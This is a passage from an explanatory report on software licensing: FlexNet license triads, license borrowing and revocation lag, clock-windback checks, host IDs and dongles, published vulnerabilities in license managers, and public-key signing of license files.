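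Users have had mixed experiences. In *Triad License Server* (2013), a thread on PTC's forum, one administrator described three servers in a single room that served 50 people in the United States and 20 elsewhere. The users abroad lost their licenses and had to restart the program even when licenses were available. The administrator suspected that the triad was too sensitive to disruptions, and had heard no complaints for some time after moving to one server. But since the three servers were in the same room, the long connections to the users abroad may have caused the problem instead. Another participant had run a triad for years and thought it was worth the trouble.

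Too many requests can also break the quorum. Revenera's *Redundant Server Failures* describes a customer that had experienced intermittent failures for years. The only pattern in the customer's measurements was that the queue of incoming connections usually overflowed when the servers lost their quorum. Revenera attributed the failures to overload and suggested serving fewer licenses from each triad or using more powerful machines. It also suggested lowering the connection limit from the default of 1,024 to the low hundreds, so that lmgrd would accept fewer connections per second.

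In a more recent case, a user on Revenera's forum posted logs from a triad on Windows (Colin, 2026, *lmgrd - Maximum connections to the server has reached*). At 3:20:08 on 18 May 2026, the primary server logged a warning that it had reached its maximum number of connections. Sixty-three seconds later, its heartbeat to the tertiary timed out. The two servers reconnected eight seconds later, and the tertiary restarted its vendor daemon.

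Colin doubted that the server had reached its limit, because it had at most 300 open connections. The usual advice for this warning was to raise the limit, and Colin asked whether a longer heartbeat interval would be more useful. The posted logs show no lost connection between the primary and secondary servers, so the triad may have kept its quorum and continued to grant licenses.

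## License borrowing for work offline

License servers, including spares, are useful only to machines that can reach them. If an engineer takes a laptop to a factory with no outside network, her program will stop within minutes of losing contact with the server. Borrowing lets her check out a license in advance and run the program without the server for a fixed period. The customer cannot reclaim the license until the period ends or she returns it.

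### How a loan runs

Suppose Tarn's customer wants to use its ten licenses for the timing program away from the office. It can do so only if Tarn permits it, by adding the keyword `BORROW` to a newly signed line:

```
INCREMENT timing tarnd 5.000 permanent 10 BORROW=336 ISSUED=02-feb-2026 SIGN="<...>"
```

The number is the longest loan in hours, in this case 14 days. Revenera's *License Borrowing with BORROW* describes the mechanism, and Intel published a worked example, with server logs, for its programming tools. At Tarn's customer a loan would run as follows:

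1. While connected to the network, the engineer sets an end date with a small utility. This does not take a license yet.
2. She starts the program. `tarnd` grants a license until the end date, and the client library writes a record of the loan on her laptop.
3. She closes the program and disconnects. The server goes on counting the license as in use. In Intel's log, the entry for the checkout has no matching entry for a checkin.
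4. Each time she opens the program during the loan, the client library reads the record on the laptop instead of asking the server.
5. At the end date, the record stops authorizing checkouts and the server puts the license back in the pool. Neither side needs a message from the other.

The setting from step 1 can make her borrow more licenses than she intended. If she also opens Tarn's router before leaving, and its license permits borrowing, she borrows that license too. She can clear the setting to prevent further loans, but Revenera's *Clearing the Borrowed License Setting* says this does not affect licenses she has already borrowed.

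The client library encrypts the borrow record so that users cannot easily forge one. Revenera's *Maintain borrow compatibility in between different version of client applications* explains that, by default, the vendor generates new keys for each build of its program. If an engineer updates the program during a trip, the new version may therefore be unable to read her borrow record. The vendor can keep the same keys across versions, but this is less secure.

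Autodesk ties each loan to the address of the network adapter the laptop was using when the license was borrowed. Autodesk's *To borrow a license* tells users to undock a laptop before borrowing if they will be working without the docking station. They may also have to keep power-saving settings from switching off the adapter.

### How long and how many

FlexNet Publisher limits loans to 168 hours (one week) unless the vendor sets a different limit. According to Revenera's *Manage max borrow duration for FlexNet licensing*, values below 60,000 hours work on most platforms, so a vendor could allow a loan of nearly seven years, but vendors choose much shorter limits. Intel kept the one-week limit and, as of 2017, asked customers who wanted longer loans to justify them. PTC Modeler, a systems-modeling program, allows loans of five minutes to ten days, according to PTC's *License Borrowing*.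 MathWorks' *Borrow Licenses* gives a maximum of 30 days for Matlab, and COMSOL's *How to Borrow and Return Licenses* gives a default maximum of one month for its physics-simulation software.

One week is also the default in FlexNet Embedded, a related Revenera product. Its server lends a client a feature for a set interval, after which the client has to request it again. The vendor sets the interval, but the client can request a different one, and the customer's administrator can impose a lower maximum. According to Revenera's *License Borrowing*, a loan cannot outlast the license it came from.

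Administrators of FlexNet Publisher can use the options file to tighten the vendor's borrowing terms but not to loosen them. `MAX_BORROW_HOURS` shortens the maximum loan period. `BORROW_LOWWATER` sets how many licenses cannot be borrowed, so a value of 3 would let Tarn's customer lend at most seven of its ten. Other entries name the users who may or may not borrow.

A discussion among administrators of DOORS, IBM's program for tracking engineering requirements, shows why they want such limits. *DOORS 9.2 License Borrowing pro and con* (SystemAdmin, 2009) describes a pool of 100 licenses that served 400 people over a day. If 100 people borrowed a license for the day, the other 300 would have none. The problem emerged when a tester borrowed a license for three months. The administrator could not find a way to get it back, so they removed the borrowing utility from the Start menu on users' machines.

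The vendor can also change the limit whenever it issues a new file. In PTC Community's *New license file has "BORROW = 1"* (2026), a customer who had moved to a new server reported that every line in the replacement file allowed loans of 1 hour, down from 720 in the old file. The customer's licenses were permanent, but they were no longer practical to use offline.

### Early return and the lost laptop

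An engineer can return a borrowed license early if the vendor allows it. She has to reconnect the laptop that holds the license to the network and run the return command there. If she runs it while disconnected, she gets an error and the license stays borrowed, according to Revenera's *Returning Borrowed License Early at the Server Side*. The administrator cannot return the license from the server, except in the unusual case where someone borrowed it onto the server itself.

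This restriction exists because the record on the laptop is enough to run the program, and the server cannot delete it while the laptop is disconnected. If the server put the license back in the pool anyway, a colleague could check it out while the engineer was still using it, and eleven copies would be running on ten licenses. The license can be returned safely only if the record is removed from the laptop.

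Suppose the engineer borrows one of the ten licenses for 14 days at 9.00 on Monday 2 March and loses the laptop two days later. Her colleagues have only nine licenses for another 12 days, until 9.00 on 16 March. The administrator can block her account and bar the laptop from the company's network, but neither step affects the loan. Anyone who finds the laptop and can log in to it can use the timing program until the 16th. With a seven-day limit, her colleagues would have waited five days for the tenth license.

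Tarn could help by signing a temporary line for one extra license that expires on 16 March. It would have to take the customer's word that the laptop was gone. If the laptop was not gone, the customer could run eleven copies until that date.

A loan can get stuck even when nobody has lost a machine, because the server may still list a license as borrowed after the user believes she has returned it. In such cases, Siemens issues a special license file, generated from the customer's current one, that clears loans. The customer must then follow a procedure on the server and on every machine that borrowed or tried to borrow a license.

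### The loan period is also the revocation lag

An administrator can stop a user with an ordinary floating license by shutting down the server, and at the default settings the program closes within about nine minutes. If the license is borrowed, the administrator may have to wait until the loan ends. A longer loan therefore lets an engineer work offline for more days but can also delay revocation by as many days.

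The table shows the effect for four loan periods, assuming that the engineer borrows again each time a loan ends and that the decision to withdraw permission is equally likely to come at any moment.

| Loan period | Loans needed for a year offline | Longest lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 7 days | About 52 | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | About 12 | 30 days | 15 days |
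| 180 days | About 2 | 180 days | 90 days |

An engineer who waits until the last day to renew her loan has to stop work if she misses one connection. If she renews a 30-day loan every 15 days, she always has at least 15 days left. But the time left then varies between 15 and 30 days, which raises the average lag from 15 days to 22.5. Someone on a six-month voyage cannot renew at all and needs the 180-day loan, which has a longer lag.

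These lags apply to the customer's administrator, who decides whether the server makes another loan. Tarn is in a weaker position because its timing license is permanent, so the server can go on lending indefinitely. Even if Tarn persuaded the customer to install a file canceling the license, an engineer who was already away could keep working until her loan ended.

Vendors can tolerate month-long loans because a borrowed license still counts against the pool. However long the engineer keeps it, the customer runs no more than the ten copies it paid for, and her colleagues have one fewer license to share. An issuer that wanted to be able to stop someone using the software, rather than just count copies, would have more reason to insist on short loans.

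### An offline machine judges the date by its own clock

The lags in the table hold only if the laptop's clock is right. FlexNet does not require the server and the laptop to synchronize their clocks, so each ends the loan according to its own clock. If the engineer's clock is three days slow, the server frees her license on 16 March but her copy runs until the 19th. The customer can run eleven copies during those three days. A user who sets the laptop's clock back gets the same result.

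Software on a disconnected machine cannot look up the true date, but it can check for signs that the clock has moved backward, which vendors call windback detection. For licenses held in files, FlexLM checks the dates on files that the operating system writes, according to IBM. If some of those dates are in the future, it treats the clock as altered and rejects the license. Future-dated files shared by other users can cause the same rejection.

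Programs that use trusted storage, the encrypted license store described earlier, can compare the clock with a time saved in the store. Revenera's *How does flex check backdating the computer in Trusted Storage* answers a vendor whose testers had extended a trial from 47 remaining days to about 107 by setting the clock back two months. Revenera replied that the vendor could switch on a check that refuses the license if the clock is more than 24 hours behind the saved time.

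The 24 hours allow for ordinary corrections and travel between time zones, but a user could also gain up to a day of extra use. Gaining the full 24 hours would double the revocation lag on a one-day loan but add less than 1 percent on a 180-day loan.

A dishonest user may be able to exploit the gap more than once. Revenera's *Clock Windback Detection Implementation Example* considers a FlexNet Embedded product that tolerates a setback of 24 hours and updates its saved time at most once every 24 hours. Revenera confirms that repeated small setbacks could keep a license working past its expiry, and advises the vendor to update the saved time at every check. That narrows the gap but does not seem to close it, because the saved time shows only that the true date is no earlier than the latest one on record. A user who kept resetting the clock to the same day would stay within the tolerance. The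 product also checks the clock only when a program acquires a license, so it would not detect a change made while the program was running.

The same check can also produce errors for honest users. If a laptop's clock is accidentally a year fast when the program saves the time, correcting the clock looks like a setback of a year. Revenera's *Clock windback detection with an FlexNet Embedded client* says the error lasts until real time catches up with the saved time, or until the machine processes a new response from the license server, which an offline machine may have no easy way to get. Error messages do not always explain the problem. Foundry's *How to resolve the "Clock setback detected" error message* notes that earlier versions of its software could report only that the license was not yet valid.

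### Clocks in dongles

A vendor that does not trust the customer's clock can supply its own. Thales, which sells the Sentinel licensing system, offers a software clock and, in some dongles, a hardware clock with a battery.

Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* explains the software version. The license manager reads the computer's clock only when it starts and then keeps its own time, so changing the computer's clock has no effect while the license manager is running. After a restart, it compares the computer's clock with the last time it recorded. If the computer is more than 24 hours behind, it blocks programs with time-limited licenses until the clock catches up. The vendor can also reset the recorded time by exchanging files with the customer. Thales acknowledges that this gives less control than a clock in the dongle, which keeps time while the computer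 is off.

The dongle's clock depends on its battery. Stromasys, which sells emulators of older computers, says in its support note *How long does the license USB dongle battery last* that the battery lasts at least three years. Its dongles draw power from the computer while plugged in, which slows the drain, and the company recommends checking the battery every six months if a dongle spends time unplugged. The customer cannot recharge the battery and has to replace the whole dongle when it runs out. Beckhoff's *C9900-L102*, a license dongle for industrial control software, has a replaceable button cell.

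When the battery in a Thales dongle runs out, the system by default stops accepting the dongle for time-limited licenses. A vendor can instead let the system fall back to the software clock. This keeps an honest customer's programs running, but it also means that a customer can get a weaker check by letting the battery run down.

Another approach is to ask a trusted server for the time. Dongles that use CodeMeter, a rival licensing system, try by default to verify the time with a server on the internet. Rockwell Automation's *Change the default CodeMeter configuration* warns that this slows down computers with no internet connection and recommends changing the setting on them. Offline computers cannot use this check, although they most need a check on their clocks. Some designers of licenses for AI chips count the chip's clock cycles instead of relying on the date.

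### When the server loses track of its loans

The server also has to keep a record of which licenses are on loan. FlexNet Publisher stores this list on disk, and the vendor daemon reloads it after a restart. Without the list, a customer with ten licenses could lend them all, restart the server and have ten more. The server that made the loans does not share its list with the other members of a triad, so Revenera does not support borrowing from triads.

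A restart can still confuse an administrator. The server's status report shows how many seconds remain on each loan, but Revenera found that a restart reset this figure to the loan's full length. Revenera's *Why is remaining linger time in lmstat showing wrong* says that the daemon does not preserve the remaining time and that Revenera declined a request to change this. Neither note makes clear whether the license also returns to the pool late or only the report is wrong.

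Replacing the license file causes more serious problems. In version 11.17.2 and earlier, a user who borrowed a license under one file could not return it after the administrator loaded another. Revenera calls this a bug and fixed it in version 11.18, but the vendor has to enable the fix. Toussaint's *License return issue* describes what seems to be the same fault, reported by a customer on PTC's forum. The server no longer showed his borrowed licenses as in use, and it rejected the return because it had no matching license. One person who replied makes it a rule never to replace the license file during a loan, and suggested asking PTC to delete the record on both the server and the borrowing machine.

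If the server no longer counts a loan, it can presumably grant that license to someone else while the borrower is still working. At Tarn's customer, a server that lost its records of four loans would offer all ten licenses, and 14 copies could run until the loans ended. The loan period limits the vendor's exposure here too, since the extra copies could run for at most two weeks under Tarn's limit but six months with 180-day loans.

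Moving a license server to new hardware can leave a borrowed license locked. Revvity Signals, which sells software for research laboratories, warns that a server with a new host ID may not recognize earlier loans. If a return fails, the license can stay unavailable to others until the loan expires.

To prevent such problems, Graphisoft, which makes the architectural design program Archicad, tells customers not to upgrade the licenses, move the server's dongle to another computer, reinstall the operating system or change the server's IP address while any license is on loan. Loans last 30 days by default, so one borrower can delay server maintenance for a month.

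### How trusted storage detects an old copy

Restoring a license server from last week's backup also restores last week's list of loans, so any license borrowed since then appears to be free. Similarly, restoring a laptop from a backup could bring back the record of a loan that the user has already returned. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old record is genuine.

Vendors developed trusted storage partly to deal with such copies. SEL's *What is a License?* explains that a license file does not change after delivery, whereas a vendor can update the rights in trusted storage. Trusted storage can therefore record that a license has left the machine or come back. Flexera's *Trusted Storage License Groups* uses the term "detachable" for licenses that can move this way. They work as floating licenses on the network, and a user can temporarily transfer one to a laptop.

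The limits on that period differ from those on ordinary borrowing. According to Revenera, the vendor cannot set a maximum length for these loans, although no loan can outlast the license on the server. With an annual license, a revocation could therefore take nearly a year to take effect. Since 2014, the options file has had an entry that limits the loan to a number of days.

Flexera's *Best Practices for Recovering Trusted Storage* (2011) describes how the software detects an old copy of the license store. The software keeps a sequence number both in the store and in an anchor, a place on the same machine that users would find hard to see or change. Every update to the store changes both numbers. If a customer backs up the store, returns a license and then restores the backup, the number in the store no longer matches the one in the anchor, and the software treats the licenses in the store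 as untrusted.

Antivirus and disk-encryption programs can cause the same mismatch by overwriting an anchor. The customer then has to request a repair from the vendor's server, which compares the machine's identifiers with those from the original activation. If all of them have changed, as can happen after a major upgrade, the server rejects the request, and the customer can only activate the software again, which uses up another license. For machines where the anchors keep failing, Flexera suggests that the vendor consider turning off some or all of them, which would remove this protection against restored backups.

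Anchors are also less useful on virtual machines. Reverting a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot restores both the store and the anchors, so their numbers still agree. Flexera's paper mentions this as an advantage for vendors who test on virtual machines, since they can easily return a machine to its state before the anchors existed. Customers can revert their machines too, so the licensing software needs another way to detect this.

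Newer license servers check whether someone has restored a snapshot. In *Trusted storage binding change detected*, Wilson tells FlexSim customers that a server using trusted storage does this every 90 seconds. If it finds a restored snapshot, the vendor daemon shuts down within about two minutes. The administrator can get the daemon working again by restarting it, so the shutdown alone does not force the customer to contact the vendor.

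A license tied to the virtual machine's own identifier gives less certain protection. According to Revenera's *How are VM cloning or snapshots mitigated to prevent license leakage*, only some virtual machines get a new identifier when someone restores a snapshot, so the license keeps working on the others.

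## Machine IDs and hardware dongles

Tarn's signature stops the customer from changing the host ID in a license file, but the customer can still change a machine's host ID. If a second server has the same ID as the first, the file is valid on both, and a customer with ten licenses for the timing program can use twenty. Vendors therefore want an identifier that customers cannot copy. They also want it to stay the same after ordinary repairs and upgrades, and it is hard to get both.

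### Network card addresses and virtual machines

FlexLM at first identified a computer by whatever ID its manufacturer provided. According to the *FLEXlm End User Manual*, Sun workstations had a unique built-in ID but machines from DEC, a rival manufacturer, did not, so on some computers FlexLM used the Ethernet address instead. This 48-bit number, also called a MAC address, identifies a network card to other machines on the same network. The `a4bb6d1207fe` in Tarn's license file is a MAC address. Revenera's *How can you enable a Flexible application to be used* acknowledges that users can change these addresses and run software outside the terms of their license.

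Revenera's *Special Host ID Types* lists alternative host IDs, including the disk's serial number and two that are only settings, the machine's network name and the user's login name. On Amazon's cloud, a license server's ID can be a public internet address that the customer rents.

Virtual machines make copying easier because the virtualization software supplies the address, not a network card of their own. Revenera's *How do You Prevent a VM From Spoofing a Device ID?* describes a vendor's test with two machines that had the same ID. Both obtained a license, but the licensing system treated the second request as a repeat from the first machine and counted one license in use instead of two. Revenera suggested also checking the UUID, an identifier that virtualization software gives each machine, or Microsoft's generation ID.

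The generation ID is more useful than the UUID because it distinguishes a copy from a move. According to Revenera, it changes when someone clones a virtual machine, but not when a cluster restarts the machine on other hardware after a failure. Revenera concedes that the UUID can stay the same in a copy made with VMware, a common virtualization product. But Revenera's *Binding in a Virtual Environment* notes that only some environments provide a generation ID. Even then, the vendor still depends on information from software the customer runs.

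A vendor can instead allow a virtual license server but tie its license to the physical host machine. FlexNet Publisher can also read an ID from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs. According to Revenera's *TPM Hostid*, this option works only on license servers that run Windows and have TPM 2.0, so it doesn't help the many chip-design customers who use Linux.

### Composite IDs

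A composite ID combines several identifiers. A utility from the vendor collects them on the customer's machine and applies a one-way hash to produce a 12-digit ID. Nobody can recover the original identifiers from that ID, according to Revenera's *Special Hostids*. For Siemens software, the identifiers include the Ethernet address, disk serial number, network name and IP address, according to *Licensing*, a note from the reseller Designfusion. To give a second server the same ID, a customer would have to match every identifier.

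The same check can also block honest customers. In one case Siemens describes, a virtual license server crashed and the customer built a new one with the old MAC address. The vendor daemon would not start because other parts of the composite ID had changed, so the customer needed a new license file.

Tying a license to a composite ID, which combines several machine identifiers, makes it harder to copy but more likely to fail for an innocent reason. Suppose a server has four identifiers, and each has a 5 percent chance of changing innocently during the year. A license tied to one of them has a 5 percent chance of failing that year. A license tied to all four fails if any of them changes. If the changes are independent, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, so the customer is almost four times as likely to need a replacement license.

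To protect the user's privacy, laptops can present a new random MAC address to each Wi-Fi network they join. Siemens found that when a laptop acting as a license server changed networks, its composite ID changed too, which invalidated the license. Siemens tells customers to turn off the randomization or tie the license to a wired adapter. If the laptop has no wired adapter, they can create a virtual one in software. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, gives the opposite advice for physical servers: the host ID should belong to a real network card or chip. A virtual adapter keeps the ID stable, but a user could probably recreate it on another machine.

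Revenera's *Resilient Hostid Handling* calls host IDs "inherently fragile" and warns that the licensing system usually flags a change of network adapter as suspected cloning. For some license servers, vendors can now turn on a more tolerant method that uses additional system information to keep the ID stable. Any such method has to accept a machine when only some of its details still match, so a dishonest customer has fewer details to copy.

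### From a fixed answer to a secret

A dongle stores the host ID outside the computer, so the customer can replace the network card, the disk or the whole machine, plug in the same dongle and keep working without a new license file. The vendor also gets a device designed to resist copying.

Programs protected by the first dongles only checked that the dongle was attached, or read a number from it, and ran if the result was correct. According to Thales' *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy*, pirates could remove the check from the program or make the program run as if the dongle were attached. Thales estimates that this might take a skilled person only a couple of hours.

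Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius (2011), in *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods*, tested a dongle of this type, with a unique ID and 128 bytes of memory, at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania. They wrote a small program that would run only if it found the right ID, and made versions in three programming languages. Using widely available tools, as an inexperienced attacker might, they defeated the check in times ranging from several minutes to a few hours. Disguising the program's code added almost no protection.

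Dongle makers often recommend putting many checks in different parts of a program, as Thales does in *Types of Attack and Their Sentinel LDK Defense*. Liutkevicius and colleagues thought this would delay an attacker by only a few minutes, but their test was an easy case because they had written the program themselves and it did little besides look for the dongle. A large engineering program would probably take longer to crack. The customer can still change the code that acts on the dongle's response, just as they can change the code that acts on a license server's denial.

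Newer dongles hold a secret key. Some contain a smart-card chip, like the one in a bank card, which prevents the user from reading its contents. The program sends the dongle some data as a challenge. The dongle uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the data and returns only the result, so the key never leaves the dongle.

If the program only compares the result with the one it expects, an attacker can still remove the comparison. A safer design makes the program depend on the result. Tarn could encrypt the tables of chip data that its router uses and have the dongle decrypt them. Anyone who removed the check would have a router without usable data. Thales recommends this kind of design, and says that a pirate would need physical access to a dongle at least once. Paying customers already have that access, so the requirement only stops outsiders.

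Other dongles run part of the program themselves, so the customer's computer never holds a complete copy. Liutkevicius and colleagues expected this design to be very hard to break but said it needed more research. They also noted that researchers had rarely evaluated dongles, so a large part of the evidence comes from vendors.

### Replay and full imitation

An attacker can replace the dongle with an emulator, software that responds in its place, instead of changing the program. Thales distinguishes limited emulators, which record a real dongle's responses and replay them, from full emulators, which imitate the dongle itself, including its encryption. Making a full emulator therefore requires the dongle's secret key.

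Replaying a dongle's recorded answers works only if the program repeats its challenges. If Tarn's router always used the same 1,000 challenges, somebody with a real dongle could eventually record all the answers. If it sent a new random 128-bit number each time, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible challenges, and the recording would almost certainly not include the answer to the next one.

A secure channel protects programs that send the dongle the same queries repeatedly. In Thales' Sentinel system, the program and the dongle encrypt their messages with a different key in every session, so messages recorded in one session are useless in another, even if the queries are identical. The channel does not stop a full emulator whose maker has obtained the secret key, and it does not protect a program from which someone has removed the checks.

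Attackers can also try to copy the hardware. Thales calls this extremely costly because attackers must analyze the device with specialized equipment and then manufacture each copy. In its current dongles, each controller works only with its own memory, so copying one dongle's memory into another produces a dongle that does not work. Thales also keeps license terms in memory that programs can read but not overwrite, to prevent users from turning a used-up license into a permanent one.

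These are a seller's claims about its own product. Walker (2008) noted in *Avoid Dongle Disasters*, a guide for users of music software, that dongles had not eliminated cracked copies.

### On the desk or on the server

A dongle lets a user move a node-locked license from one workstation to another. Rockwell Automation's *What is a "node-locked" activation?* explains that customers can copy the activation file to several computers, but the software runs only on the one with the dongle. Remote access can bypass this limit. Thales warns that, with some operating systems, one dongle might enable the software on several remote desktops at once, so its system blocks remote use unless the license allows it.

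A dongle on the license server can control an entire pool. Tarn would put the dongle's number where the network card's address used to be:

```
SERVER lic01 FLEXID=9-5a0c71e4 27000
```

The engineers' own machines don't need dongles. If the server fails, the customer can move the dongle to another machine, give that machine the same network name and start the daemon with the same license file, without asking Tarn for a new signature. But if the dongle breaks or is lost, every engineer loses access to Tarn's software. The server can also be a virtual machine if the virtualization software can pass the USB connection through to it, according to Revenera's *Binding Solutions in a Virtual Environment*.

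FlexNet Publisher can lock a license to a dongle and still let it float on the network. Revenera's *Node-Locked to a FlexNet ID Dongle with FLOAT_OK* explains that the license floats only while its dongle is attached to the license server. Revenera's *FLEXID with FLOAT_OK Example* describes a customer with two dongles on its server, each carrying one license, so any two people on the network can use the program at the same time. An engineer can work at home by plugging one of the dongles into her own computer, which leaves her colleagues one license to share.

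Taking a dongle home serves the same purpose as borrowing a license. The dongle can be in only one place, so nobody can use the license at home and in the office at once. The server does not need to record the loan, and a wrong clock cannot extend it. But the license returns to the pool only when the engineer brings the dongle back.

### Possession of a dongle does not fix its location

A dongle shows that somebody has it but doesn't show where that person is, and many customers choose dongles for this reason. In *floating license locked to a dongle?*, a post on Flexera's forum, a vendor asks for help with a customer who wants its floating licenses tied to a dongle so that the server is easy to move. A dongle on a license server is even weaker evidence of where people use the software, since engineers may connect to that server from another city or country.

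FlexNet Publisher has one host ID that relates to place, a range of IP addresses to which a vendor can limit a feature. Revenera describes this as "implying geographic area", but the implication is weak. One of Revenera's examples uses addresses beginning 10.10.10, which belong to a private range that any company anywhere can use on its internal network. A virtual private network (VPN) can also give a distant computer an address on the office network.

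To restrict use to one site, Tarn would have to write the restriction into its contract and then inspect the site or find other evidence of where the software was running. An ID built into an AI chip has the same limitation, because it identifies the chip but not the country it is in.

### Lost, broken and unsupported dongles

Because the license is in the dongle, a user who loses the dongle may have to buy the software again. Walker gives the most detailed account of the terms, but his examples come from music software, where many users buy their own dongles. Engineering firms may therefore be able to negotiate better terms.

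The most common accident Walker describes is a dongle crushed between the back of a computer and a wall. Others break when somebody steps on them. At schools and businesses, thieves take dongles because they look like memory sticks, then throw them away. Walker avoided these problems by fixing his own dongles inside his computer's case, which makes them less convenient to move.

A user with a broken dongle could usually get a replacement, but had to send back the old one first and could not run the software in the meantime. If the dongle held licenses from several companies, the user might have to send it to each of them in turn. Pace, which makes the iLok dongle, sold a $30-a-year plan that supplied temporary licenses for several weeks, but some software companies did not take part. One user who had paid for the plan on two iLoks had both fail within six weeks, and each time he could not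 use one company's products for about five days.

Terms for lost and stolen dongles were worse. Some companies issued new licenses if the customer had a police report number, and others charged a fee or offered a discount. Two large companies, Steinberg and Waves, required customers to buy the software again. Most household insurers would replace the dongle but not the licenses on it, which could be worth far more.

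It makes sense for a vendor to treat broken and lost dongles differently, because a customer can return a broken one to prove that it is no longer in use. With a lost dongle, Tarn would have to take the customer's word, as with the lost laptop. The laptop's loan at least had an end date, but a permanent license on a dongle does not, so a vendor that wants to be generous about losses has a reason to put expiry dates on its dongles and renew them regularly.

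An undamaged dongle can also stop working. Dongles need a driver, software that lets the operating system communicate with the device, and a new operating system may not support the old driver. In 2008 the iLok dongle worked with Mac OS X 10.3.9 and later, except 10.4.4. Older dongles plug into a parallel port, which new computers seldom have, so their owners need an adapter card or a replacement dongle. Windows can also switch off an idle USB port to save power. A program that checks for its dongle at that moment may not find it, and then stops as if the dongle had been unplugged.

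### Security flaws in the licensing software

Dongles and license servers need supporting software on the customer's computers. This software often accepts network connections and runs with extensive privileges, so a flaw in it can let an attacker into the customer's systems.

When researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested the defenses of industrial firms, they repeatedly found the license manager for Sentinel dongles, which then belonged to Gemalto and now belong to Thales. In January 2018, Kaspersky's *A silver bullet for the attacker* reported 14 flaws in the program. Most could be used to crash it, but some could give an attacker full control of the computer. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Several more vulnerabilities found and closed in popular license manager* (2017) had already warned that plugging in a dongle could automatically install the vulnerable software.

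Kaspersky cited a 2011 estimate that Sentinel had 40 percent of the license control market in North America and more than 60 percent in Europe. Companies including ABB and General Electric used it in their products. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, rated the worst flaw 9.9 in its advisory *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager* and listed health care, financial services and government buildings among the affected sectors.

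Gemalto had a corrected version by July 2017, but many people who needed it did not know about it. Kaspersky had reported the first 11 flaws early that year and heard about the patch only in late June, after repeated requests. Gemalto said it had notified its customers through their online accounts. But after Kaspersky published its findings, it heard from several software developers who did not know about the problem and were still using vulnerable versions. Gemalto's direct customers were software companies, which had to pass the update on to their own users.

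CodeMeter, from the German company Wibu-Systems, had a similar problem in 2020. Sharon Brizinov and Tal Keren of the security company Claroty found six flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave the worst the maximum severity score of 10. CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)* links to notices from 15 manufacturers with affected products, including Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. Claroty warned that carmakers, medical device makers and others might not know they had CodeMeter.

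One of the six flaws was in the code that checks signatures on license files. For one type of CodeMeter license, an attacker without the vendor's signing key could forge a file that the software accepted as genuine.

Even a flaw that only crashes the license manager can do serious damage. CISA warned that attackers could use the CodeMeter flaws to prevent other companies' software from working normally. If a program stops working when it can't verify its license, an attacker can keep a factory's engineers from using it by crashing the license manager.

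Flaws appeared in these products years before Kaspersky's work and have continued to appear since. ICS-CERT's *Safenet Sentinel and 7-T Input Sanitization Vulnerability* (2011) described one in Sentinel, and BeyondMachines' *Wibu Systems license management critical but impacts multiple products* reports one in CodeMeter from August 2023 with a severity score of 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-2658* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in FlexNet Publisher that could let an ordinary user of a license server gain greater privileges. Tenable's *CVE-2026-3457* (2026) covers another flaw in Sentinel.

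In August 2026 Wibu-Systems fixed five more flaws in CodeMeter. Vector, which makes engineering tools, told customers in its notice *WIBU CodeMeter Runtime* (2026) that only computers acting as network license servers were at risk. Sixteen days later, the Dutch cybersecurity center NCSC-NL published *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in CodeMeter Runtime van Wibu-Systems* (2026), which also lists a flaw that someone with local access to a computer could exploit.

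| Reported | Software | Highest score | Corrected version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Sentinel | 9.9 | 7.6 | ICS-CERT |
| 2020 | CodeMeter | 10.0 | 7.10a | CISA |
| January 2025 | FlexNet Publisher | 8.5 (newer scale) | 2024 R1 | INCIBE |
| March 2026 | Sentinel | 8.3 (newer scale), 5.4 (older scale) | 10.22 | Tenable |
| August 2026 | CodeMeter | 8.6 | 8.41a and 9.10 | NCSC-NL |

The scores measure only the harm a flaw could cause. The US advisories on Sentinel and on the 2020 CodeMeter flaws stated that no public attack tools were known to target them. Revenera's *Elevated privilege issue discovered in FlexNet Publisher license server* reports no known attacks on customers through a flaw fixed in version 2022 R3.

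Updates can still take a long time to reach everyone. On 14 August 2025, Siemens (2025) published an advisory on another CodeMeter flaw, which had a severity score of 8.2. CISA warned that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on affected systems. Siemens added a corrected version of Desigo CC, its building-management software, to the advisory in January 2026, and one for its Sentron power-monitoring software on 10 March, almost seven months after the first notice. Customers could update CodeMeter themselves in the meantime, but only if they knew their building-management software contained it.

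## Counterfeit keys, phone-home reports and audits

A customer who copies a host ID or imitates a dongle is using a genuine license on the wrong machine. Someone who can forge the license itself doesn't need to do either, because they can make it valid for any machine, number of copies and expiry date. Vendors responded with stronger signatures, but people could get around those too, so some vendors also added code that reports apparent misuse.

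### The secret inside the program

Early FlexLM license files had a short code where Tarn's file has its signature. The vendor computed this code from the license terms and a secret number. When the program read the file, it repeated the calculation and compared the result with the code. If a customer had changed the 4 to a 40, the two didn't match and the program rejected the line.

The program needed the secret number to repeat the calculation, so every copy the vendor shipped contained it. The vendor could disguise the number, but customers ran the program on their own machines and could study it for as long as they liked. Anyone who recovered the number could produce a valid code for any feature, with any host ID and no expiry date. The program could not detect the forgery because the code was exactly what the vendor would have computed.

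A single skilled person could cause widespread harm by putting the calculation into a small program, called a key generator, that others could use without understanding how it worked.

The vendor, Tarn, had no easy remedy. It could choose a new secret for the next version of its router, but it would have to send every customer a new license file. The old version would still accept forged files, and an engineer who did not need the latest features could keep using it for years.

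### What public-key signatures fix

Later versions of FlexLM could use public-key signatures, which need one key to sign and another to verify. Tarn keeps the signing key on its own premises, and the program contains only the verification key, which cannot create signatures.

This small example uses RSA, a common signature scheme. FlexLM uses different mathematics but divides the keys in the same way. Suppose Tarn puts the numbers 33 and 3 in its program and keeps the number 7 secret. Its software reduces a license line to a number, here 4. Tarn signs the line by raising 4 to the power 7, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 16. The program checks the signature by cubing 16, dividing by 33 and confirming that the remainder is 4.

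```
Tarn signs:          4^7  = 16,384   remainder 16
The program checks:  16^3 =  4,096   remainder  4
```

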